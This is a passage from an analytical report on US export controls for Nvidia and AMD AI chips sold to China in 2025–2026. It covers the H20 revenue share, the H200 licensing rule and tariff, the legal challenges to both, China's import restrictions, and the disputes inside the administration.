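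Another possible defence is that Nvidia agreed to pay voluntarily, and a voluntary payment is arguably not a fee. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not explicitly state the deal as a condition. But Trump had described the payment as what he wanted in return for allowing the sales, and Nvidia could not make them without a licence. A court might well doubt that the company was free to refuse.

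The Constitution raises two further problems. The first is that only Congress may levy taxes. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise general revenue. A 15 percent charge would bring in $150 million on a licence for $1 billion of chips and $1.5 million on a licence for $10 million of chips, though BIS might do about the same work on each. Tom's Hardware notes that the State Department charges arms manufacturers an annual fee, but a statute provides for that fee and the amount does not depend on sales.

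The other problem is the Export Clause, which forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has also used it to strike down taxes on export shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports, though it allowed a general income tax on a company that mainly exported. The government may charge exporters for services if the charge roughly matches their use of them. A charge set as a percentage of the goods' value usually fails that test, and the H20 share, unlike the income tax, applied only to exports.

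The best answer to this objection is that the H20 may never have been an export "from any State", because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China without bringing it to the United States. Dong concedes that some cases limit the Export Clause to goods leaving American soil, although the Supreme Court has not directly decided this. If that reading is correct, the clause would not stop the H20 share, but ECRA still might. Congress could amend ECRA to permit such fees, but it cannot authorise a tax that the clause forbids.

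### Who could sue?

ECRA exempts BIS from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, but courts can still hear constitutional claims. Dong argues that they can also hear claims that BIS broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, such as the ban on fees. A plaintiff would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government's action caused and a court could remedy.

Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates because they would be the ones paying. But as the Congressional Research Service points out about the H200 charge, a company that won such a case could lose its licences, so it has little reason to bring one. Dong therefore looks to companies that the licences might hurt. Her candidates include:

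- Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which would face more competition at home.
- Cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, who might buy their own instead.
- American AI developers whose Chinese rivals would gain computing power.
- Customers elsewhere who might wait longer or pay more for chips.

All of these plaintiffs would have to show that the government issued the licences because of the payment. Trump's remark about being paid supports this, but officials had assured Nvidia of licences in July, weeks before anyone announced a revenue share. The government could therefore argue that it would have licensed the H20 anyway, in which case striking down the payment would leave the plaintiffs facing the same competition.

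States that tax Nvidia would not have this difficulty, because their injury would come from the payment itself. Dong gives the usual formula for a state's corporate tax:

State tax = state rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ total sales)

If Nvidia paid 15 percent on $50 million of H20 sales and could not pass the cost on to its customers, its net income would fall by $7.5 million. A state with an 8 percent tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $60,000 in tax revenue (8% × $7.5 million × 10%). Even a small loss might be enough for standing to sue, but the state would lose nothing until Nvidia paid.

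Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026 over the later H200 arrangement, citing ECRA's ban on fees. They asked for access to company records, not for an order ending the payments.

### Was the share ever written into a rule or paid?

By 19 November 2025, more than three months after the announcement, the government had published no regulation requiring the 15 percent. Nvidia described the share in its August 2025 quarterly report as an "expectation" that officials had expressed, and warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. In November it put the expectation at "15% or more" and said it might pay if the government issued a regulation, which suggests that it did not yet consider itself bound to do so.

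The November report records no payment. If Nvidia had paid in full, the government would have received about $7.5 million on the $50 million of licensed sales. In August, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to the call transcript published by AlphaStreet. The government's share of that would have been $300 million to $750 million.

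### Beijing's response

The US issued the licences just as the Chinese government turned against the chip. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which would let someone secretly access or control the chip. State media then called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware.

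Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. In a filing, it traced the suspicion to proposals in the US Congress to require certain features in its chips, and warned that the US government might demand mechanisms for tracking chips or disabling them remotely. Beijing may have exaggerated the danger to help Chinese chipmakers, but it could cite American politicians' own proposals.

China's antitrust regulators added to the pressure on 15 September, when they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which they had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. They said Nvidia had done so by selling Chinese customers degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US export controls, so the finding made it a potential offence in China to sell the only chips that Washington would allow.

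The language of Nvidia's reports changed over the same months. In August, it wrote that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors. In November, it wrote that the government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products, including those designed to meet US rules. Its H20 sales fell accordingly:

| Quarter ended | H20 sales |
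|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the April notice took effect |
| 27 July 2025 | About $650 million, none of it to China |
| 26 October 2025 | "Insignificant"; about $50 million under the August licences by 19 November |

Chinese companies had wanted the H20 in the spring (see the first row). When Washington lifted its restriction, Nvidia could sell the chip again, but its customers still needed Beijing's permission to buy it. The April notice had made that permission harder to get because it gave Chinese officials a good reason to distrust American supply. A US official had stopped billions of dollars of deliveries with a notice to one company, and a licence would not prevent that from happening again.

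It is hard to know how much of the collapse was due to the April halt. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and the dispute over backdoors had a different origin. Beijing may also have been waiting for a better chip, though it hesitated over the H200 as well. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that China's government had not yet let companies buy the H200 because it wanted them to invest in domestic suppliers (Reuters, *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026).

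The distrust did not end sales permanently. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H20 and H200 generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But that was more than a year after the first H20 licences, and only about half of what Nvidia had sold in the weeks before the April notice.

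## What did approval of the H200 permit, and how many chips arrived?

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. BIS put the policy into its regulations in January 2026. By 11 May, US officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. Deliveries began over the following months, but the Chinese government let in far fewer chips than US officials had approved, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

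### The announcement of December 2025

Trump announced the decision on social media on 8 December. According to the Congressional Research Service, he asked for 25 percent but did not say of what, and said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. He had met Chinese President Xi Jinping that autumn, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied for months to sell more in China.

The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, so approving it was a much larger concession. Supporters had defended H20 sales partly by arguing that the chip was far behind what American companies could buy. That argument was weaker for the H200, which was one generation behind Nvidia's best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 as fully capable of training modern large models.

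The administration relied instead on the argument about Chinese dependence. Tom's Hardware reports that officials came to think H200 sales could slow China's push for its own chips, as long as the United States withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's BIS, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, 2026).

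Officials began reviewing licence applications without waiting for a new rule. Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) reports that the reviews were under way by the third week of December.

### What the January rule changed

The rule of 15 January 2026 moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

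The earlier thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, and that gap made the H20 so useful for running models. BIS wrote the new rule to release the H200 and included a bandwidth limit, but set it about 35 percent above the H200's bandwidth, so the limit did not restrict that chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for:

- Chips at or above either limit. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well over.
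- Chips shipped to China from anywhere other than the United States, including directly from the factory in Taiwan.
- Sales to the overseas operations of companies based in China.
- Sales to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

Under the BIS rules, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could apply for H200s for a data centre in Beijing and get a case-by-case review, but BIS would probably refuse an application for the same chips in Malaysia. It gave no reason for treating chips in China more leniently than chips a Chinese company would hold abroad.

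Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Some Blackwell chips reached Chinese developers anyway. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with the chips for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns could not show whether the developers had smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad.

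### The volume cap

An exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The US total includes shipments from when the chip first went on sale in the country to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 1 million to China and Macau.

BIS described the cap as a number of chips in the introduction to the rule, but as their combined total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation. The two measures give the same result for a single model such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP. They could differ if an exporter sold several versions with different TPPs and BIS counted them together.

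Because the cap is half of a chip's US sales, an advanced chip designed solely for China would have a cap of zero. BIS also required chips to have been on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore could not use case-by-case review to sell another China-only model like the A800 or H800. It could still sell weaker products that fell outside the controls. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

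The cap has a weakness as a limit on China's computing power. It depends on how many chips Americans have bought, including in years when the H200 was Nvidia's leading product, and rises with every new American purchase. It takes no account of how many chips China could have without endangering the United States. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much looser aim than keeping them low.

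### Supply, testing and customer checks

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. The sales may not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

Nvidia could meet these conditions easily at first. It planned to fill the initial orders from existing stock, shipping 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or about 40,000 to 80,000 chips, and said that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply American customers. But Reuters also reported that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it would add production capacity, with orders opening in the second quarter of 2026. Dong points out that Blackwell chips use the same TSMC manufacturing processes as the H200 and that TSMC has little spare capacity, so making more H200s for China might displace other chips. To check Nvidia's promise, BIS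 would have to know what TSMC would have made instead.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. Testing would reveal whether an exporter had shipped a faster chip than it described, but not how the buyer planned to use it.

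The customer checks serve that purpose. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. It must also list any cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their leading models, so the condition would be a serious restriction if BIS enforced it.

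All these checks are hard to enforce. Under the January rule, a chip far more powerful than the H20 can go to China based on what its buyer tells the exporter. BIS can refuse doubtful customers and has promised to verify certifications, but it has few ways of finding out who is using the chips once they are in a Chinese data centre.

### Turning the payment into a tariff

The government had never published a regulation requiring the 15 percent share of H20 revenue. For the H200, it used a tariff. Trump signed the proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), on 14 January, the day before the BIS rule took effect. Together they work as follows:

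1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them to the United States, because only exports from there qualify for case-by-case review and the laboratory tests must take place there.
3. The government collects 25 percent of the chips' value as an import duty.
4. After the tests, Nvidia ships the chips to China under its licence.

The proclamation taxes chips whose specifications fall within either of two narrow ranges. One range, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, covers the H200, and the other covers the MI325X. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that the tariff was meant for these two chips on their way to China. The older H100 is weak enough to qualify for case-by-case review, but its bandwidth is too low for the tariff to apply.

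Almost all chips for use in the United States are exempt. The exemptions cover large data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and government use. The Commerce Secretary can add more.

Other provisions make the duty hard to avoid. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out this refund, called drawback. Companies can also usually hold goods duty-free in a foreign-trade zone and then send them abroad, but BIS requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", which legally excludes these zones.

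### Does the tariff answer the legal objections?

Unlike the H20 share, the tariff has at least an arguable basis in statute. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees on imports. In February 2026, it ruled that another law Trump had used, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorise tariffs, but observed that Section 232 does authorise duties.

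It is less clear that Section 232 authorises this duty. The proclamation describes American dependence on foreign chips as the threat, yet the duty spares nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use. It falls mainly on chips that enter the United States only because BIS requires them to. Trump also announced the 25 percent charge two weeks before the Commerce Department sent him its findings on 22 December. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court could see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs in order to adjust imports.

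Supporters can reply that the tariff might apply to some chips meant for American use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232. The option of making the chips domestically helps the legal argument but had little practical value in January 2026, when the United States fully manufactured only about 10 percent of the chips it needed, according to the same proclamation.

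ECRA's ban on licence fees remains a problem for the import duty. The government can argue that a duty under a separate law has nothing to do with an application to BIS. Dong replies that the duty only moved payment from the licensing office to the border. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ban's words "in connection with" could cover a charge imposed under another statute. Trump had announced the permission and the payment together, so the government would have a hard time convincing a court that they were unrelated.

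The government's solution also made the constitutional problem worse. It could defend its share of H20 sales against the ban on export taxes because those chips might never enter the United States, but the H200s are shipped from there. Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, argues that the licence, the American testing and the import duty together amount to the export tax that the Constitution prohibits. The government answers that it collects the money when the chips arrive, not when they leave. But the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on services closely tied to exporting, and compulsory testing on the way to China looks like such a service.

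The tariff therefore best addresses the objection that no statute authorised the charge. The objection based on the fee ban is about as strong as before, and the one based on the export clause is stronger.

### How much computing power was at stake?

China's own production gives a sense of scale. The lower estimates of its output for 2025 ran from 200,000 to 400,000 AI chips. Suppose that every Chinese chip was as fast as an H200 and that all 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 were H200s. Delivering them would have given China as much processing power as 2.2 to 4.4 years of its own production at the 2025 rate:

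880,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.2

880,000 ÷ 200,000 = 4.4

The assumption probably overstates the speed of Chinese chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese firms had yet to match the H200, so the true figures based on 2025 production are probably higher. But Chinese output probably grew in 2026, which would lower the figures.

The result, and much of the disagreement over H200 sales, depends mainly on how many chips China can make. If Huang's estimate of four to five million was right, 880,000 H200s would have added only about a fifth to a year's production, before accounting for their greater speed. If China already has plenty of chips, refusing to sell more costs Nvidia money and achieves little, but if it has few, the approved sales were very large relative to its supply. Evidence of shortage in 2026 makes Huang's figure hard to believe. According to CNA, an eight-chip H200 server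 cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

Those who favoured sales also replied that the American lead was what mattered, regardless of Chinese production. Under the cap, American customers would have at least two H200s for each one that went to China, and they alone could buy Blackwell and Rubin chips freely. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were only about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

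This is a reasonable reply if the worry is that Chinese companies will overtake American ones. It is less reassuring about the dangers BIS cited for its 2022 chip controls, such as weapons design and surveillance. A Chinese weapons laboratory needs only enough computing power for its own work, not more than the United States has, and each additional chip could help.

Chinese officials seem to have shared supporters' view that H200 sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers. They held emergency meetings in December 2025 over whether to let the H200 in, and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each purchase. Their concern is some evidence that the sales would have this effect. But if the Chinese government expects American chips to weaken its own industry, it can refuse them, which limits what the policy can achieve.

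### From approval to delivery

Nvidia told Chinese clients in December 2025 that it hoped to start shipping by mid-February. The timetable depended on Beijing, which had not yet approved any purchases. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. As of 11 May, nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved, but none had been delivered.

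Beijing relaxed its position somewhat in the summer. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved. Officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

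Beijing could import H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. This makes technical sense because the H200's advantage over the H20 is much greater in training than in running models.

By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, one person told Reuters in the article carried by CNA. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

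| H200s | What the number represents | H20s with the same combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to each of several Chinese companies | 67,000 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | Nvidia's planned first shipments | 267,000 to 535,000 |
| 200,000 | Upper end of the approvals reported from Beijing | 1.3 million |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 4.0 million |
| 880,000 | US approvals by 11 May 2026, if all were H200s | 5.9 million |

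Even 10,000 H200s, the smallest number in the table, could reach the Diffusion Rule's training threshold for controlling model weights in about two months at full speed. Training would take longer in practice because developers rarely get near full speed, but each of these companies had received enough chips to train a very large model.

### Can the revenue and the Hong Kong figure both be right?

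Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. If that money had paid for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000. Based on prices CNA reports, an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. If the chip accounted for two-thirds of that, it cost about $25,000, and $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips.

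That is close to the reported deliveries. If each of the ten companies Washington cleared had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000. The match is weak evidence, because the price is a guess, "several" companies may mean fewer than ten, and the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H20. Financial Express notes that Nvidia did not say how much of it came from the H200.

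Both figures can therefore be right if most of the Hong Kong chips had not been sold, or at least not recorded as sales, by 25 October. A manufacturer normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia still owned would appear as inventory. Sales in an earlier quarter are a less likely explanation, because investors would probably have heard about them. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion, about 16 percent of the $96.2 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to July.

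The tariff makes the stockpile harder to explain. If all 600,000 chips had passed through the United States at a value of $25,000 each, the duty would have been $3.75 billion, more than Nvidia's entire licensed sales for the quarter. Beijing had not agreed to admit the chips and had reportedly been willing to consider at most a third as many. Nvidia or its customers may have bet that Beijing would change its mind. Alternatively, the declared value may have been much lower, or some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong by another route.

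The Hong Kong figure may also be too high. It comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The $2.4 billion figure deserves more confidence because Nvidia itself reported it to investors.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

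There were reasons for it in both capitals. In Washington, BIS had just issued its rule on rented computing power, and members of both parties were pressing Nvidia over China's access to its chips. Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned five days before the call. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. In Beijing, officials were still blocking large imports, and if the Hong Kong stockpile was close to its reported size, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

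The timing suggests that American politics played a part, but the stockpile alone would have been enough of a commercial reason. The US government had not withdrawn its permission. Case-by-case review still applied to the H200 when Nvidia stopped shipping, so the company could resume without a new rule.

The halt also did not affect the chips already in Hong Kong. If Beijing lets them in, China could gain as much processing power as four million H20s.

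## Why was US policy so easy to reverse?

US chip policy was easy to reverse because the law left nearly every decision to the president and the officials who work for him. None of the changes between April 2025 and November 2026 needed a vote in Congress, prior public consultation or another country's consent. Officials' reasons for changing course so often came from trade talks with China, Nvidia's access to Trump, and disagreement among his advisers about what chip controls are for.

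### What the law asks of BIS

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The same duties apply when an agency repeals a rule. In 1983, the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency had not given an adequate reason for the repeal.

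ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirements for notice, comment and court review, with narrow exceptions such as hearings before a civil penalty (section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code). The president must instead tell two congressional committees in advance about any amendment to the export regulations and explain its "intent and rationale". The committees cannot stop the amendment, and the president need not tell them about a licence or a notice to a single company.

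The exemption makes sense when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightens a control, because a long consultation would give Chinese buyers months to stock up. That reason doesn't apply when BIS loosens a control, since waiting for comments would do the United States little harm. But the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act covers both cases, and BIS relied on it to put its H200 rule into force on the day of publication.

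| Decision | Legal step | Who could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to H20 sales, April 2025 | Notice to Nvidia | The president; a court, on narrow grounds |
| End of the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Press release and an instruction to staff | The president; Congress, by passing a law |
| H20 licences, August 2025 | Licences for one company's sales | The president, on appeal from another department |
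| Case-by-case review for the H200, January 2026 | Final rule without prior comment | The president; Congress, by a resolution he could veto |
| Limits on rented computing power, November 2026 | Interim final rule, with 60 days for comments after publication | The president; Congress, by a resolution he could veto |

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can object to a licence and take the dispute to higher committees, but the president decides the final appeal. Congress can overturn any of these decisions by passing a law, though overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

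Congress also has trouble opposing licences it cannot discuss in public. The number of chips Commerce had approved for China became widely known only on 19 November 2026, six months after the period it covered. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to release the figures. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips and Commerce had approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

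### The ZTE precedent

Trump had already traded away an export control in his first term. In 2017, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff responsible, BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

ZTE built its products around American chips, so within a month of the ban the company said it had stopped its main operations. Trump then announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost, and linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board, and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July,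 about three months after imposing it.

Congress tried to reverse Trump's ZTE deal. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators removed the provision before the final vote. Trump signed the bill that August. It also contained ECRA, the law that gave BIS its present powers.

The ZTE case differed from the H20 case because BIS had banned supplies to ZTE as a punishment, and companies that break the law often settle by paying a fine and changing their management. The new monitors at least addressed the original offence. Nvidia had broken no rule by selling the H20, and giving the government a share of its revenue did nothing to reduce the risk that officials had cited. But in both cases, Trump treated a security restriction as something he could lift on the right terms, and no other branch of government stopped him.

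### Bargaining with China

China had its own leverage in 2025. In April, it began requiring licences for exports of several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the two governments agreed to suspend some of their export controls as part of a trade truce.

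On 12 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its side of the bargain, a one-year suspension of a rule it had issued only six weeks earlier. The rule had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. This is the clearest case of Washington trading away an export control in 2025, but the rule concerned who could buy American technology in general, not which chips Nvidia could sell.

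Bargaining explains the chip decisions less well. According to current and former officials cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*, Trump wanted to discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi in Busan, but his advisers talked him out of it. Xi left without any concession on chips. Thirty-nine days later, Trump approved the H200. It would be odd if this were a delayed concession to Beijing, because Chinese officials then spent months keeping most of the chips out, though they may have valued the end of an American restriction more than the chips themselves.

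The November 2026 rule also fits poorly with the idea that the government put trade first. BIS released it two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for another meeting with Xi, with the truce due to expire on 10 January. A government with that priority would probably have waited. But a new control can be given up later in negotiations, and Trump still had a month and a half of talks ahead.

Trade talks seem to have made officials slower to impose new restrictions, and they contributed to the H20 licences, but they do not explain why the administration later approved a much stronger chip. Neither party's public account describes the whole record. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it ran the most rigorous export controls in modern history, according to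 Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### Nvidia's access to Trump

Jensen Huang's meetings with Trump fit the timing better. At a meeting with Trump in July 2025, Huang got permission for Nvidia to sell the H20 again, according to the Norwegian business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Lutnick said that Huang and Trump had discussed the H200 "more than a dozen times" before Trump approved it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Radar Online's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's Boast* (2026) reports that on a podcast in January 2026, Lutnick recalled promising Huang "really easy access to the president".

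Nvidia was lobbying Congress at the same time. With White House support, it helped keep the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, out of the 2025 defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

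Trump also had financial ties to Nvidia. The Week's *Lutnick feels the heat over Nvidia scandal* cites Bloomberg columnist Timothy O'Brien, who pointed out that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and that Trump owned millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. These ties are good reasons for Congress to investigate, but they do not show that Trump approved the sales in return. Some officials also already believed the argument Huang was making, so his influence is hard to separate from theirs.

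Huang's access had limits. It did not prevent the April 2025 halt to H20 sales or win him Blackwell sales, though he lobbied hard for them before the Busan meeting. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US intelligence suspected her of working for China, which the Chinese government denied. Huang returned within two weeks, with Trump's encouragement, but the new limits on rented computing power stayed in force.

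A more serious allegation is that Commerce shut down dozens of inquiries into diverted Nvidia chips, some after meetings with the company. Unnamed officials told CBS this, according to The New Republic's *Lutnick Meddled in Nvidia Probes*. A spokesperson for Lutnick called the claims of interference "completely false". Another unnamed person, familiar with the Megaspeed investigation, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened in it. The documents that the Senate Banking Committee has ordered Commerce to keep may settle the question. If the allegation is true, Nvidia's influence extended well beyond the published decisions to enforcement, which weakened the controls because breaches went uninvestigated.

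Huang's access to Trump probably mattered most when the president's advisers were divided. Huang could reach Trump whenever he wanted and give him a reason to approve a sale, but he lost when nearly all of the president's senior aides opposed him.

### Commerce has the pen

The advisers' disagreements became public in November 2026. US authorities suspected Megaspeed of diverting billions of dollars of Nvidia chips to China, an accusation the company denied. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign buyers. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

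Axios, drawing on six senior sources, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had resisted carrying it out. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump told his officials to go ahead anyway, and Lutnick then offered to come back with options, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, which summarises the Axios reports. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed.

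If Axios is right, the president's approval was not enough to tighten a control while the responsible department was reluctant, because someone still had to draft the rule or add the company to the list. Loosening can take much less work. Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule with an instruction to its staff, and an agency can weaken almost any control by doing nothing when companies break it.

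The Entity List was meant to be easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the export regulations, a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. In practice, though, Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the entries, and Megaspeed stayed off the list until November.

The White House got around the problem by having Treasury and the National Security Council write the new rule on rented computing power. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in an article carried by NDTV that officials in Beijing attributed the new curbs to the divisions in Washington.

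The scandal over Megaspeed and Huang is a competing explanation. The allegations became public on 29 October, a week before Trump gave his third approval. Members of both parties were demanding answers, and Commerce could no longer delay without political damage.

But much of the information was old. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Marco Rubio, Secretary of State and Trump's national security adviser, had overseen a classified memo, dated 30 March 2026, about Huang's relationship. Lutnick was among those who received it, according to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026). The main change in the autumn was that the public found out, which strengthened the officials who had wanted to act since the spring.

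### Two theories of what controls are for

These disputes reflect two different ideas of how chip controls should help the United States. The first, the denial theory, is that controls should keep computing power away from China. BIS wrote its 2022 rules on this basis and revised them a year later to "close loopholes" and ensure they would "remain durable", according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

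According to the dependence theory, the United States gains more if China keeps building on American products. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to make them dependent on American technology while keeping the best chips back. Huang made a similar case that October, arguing that China has about half of the world's AI developers and that "we need to be in China to win their developers", as Combs (2025) reports in *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*.

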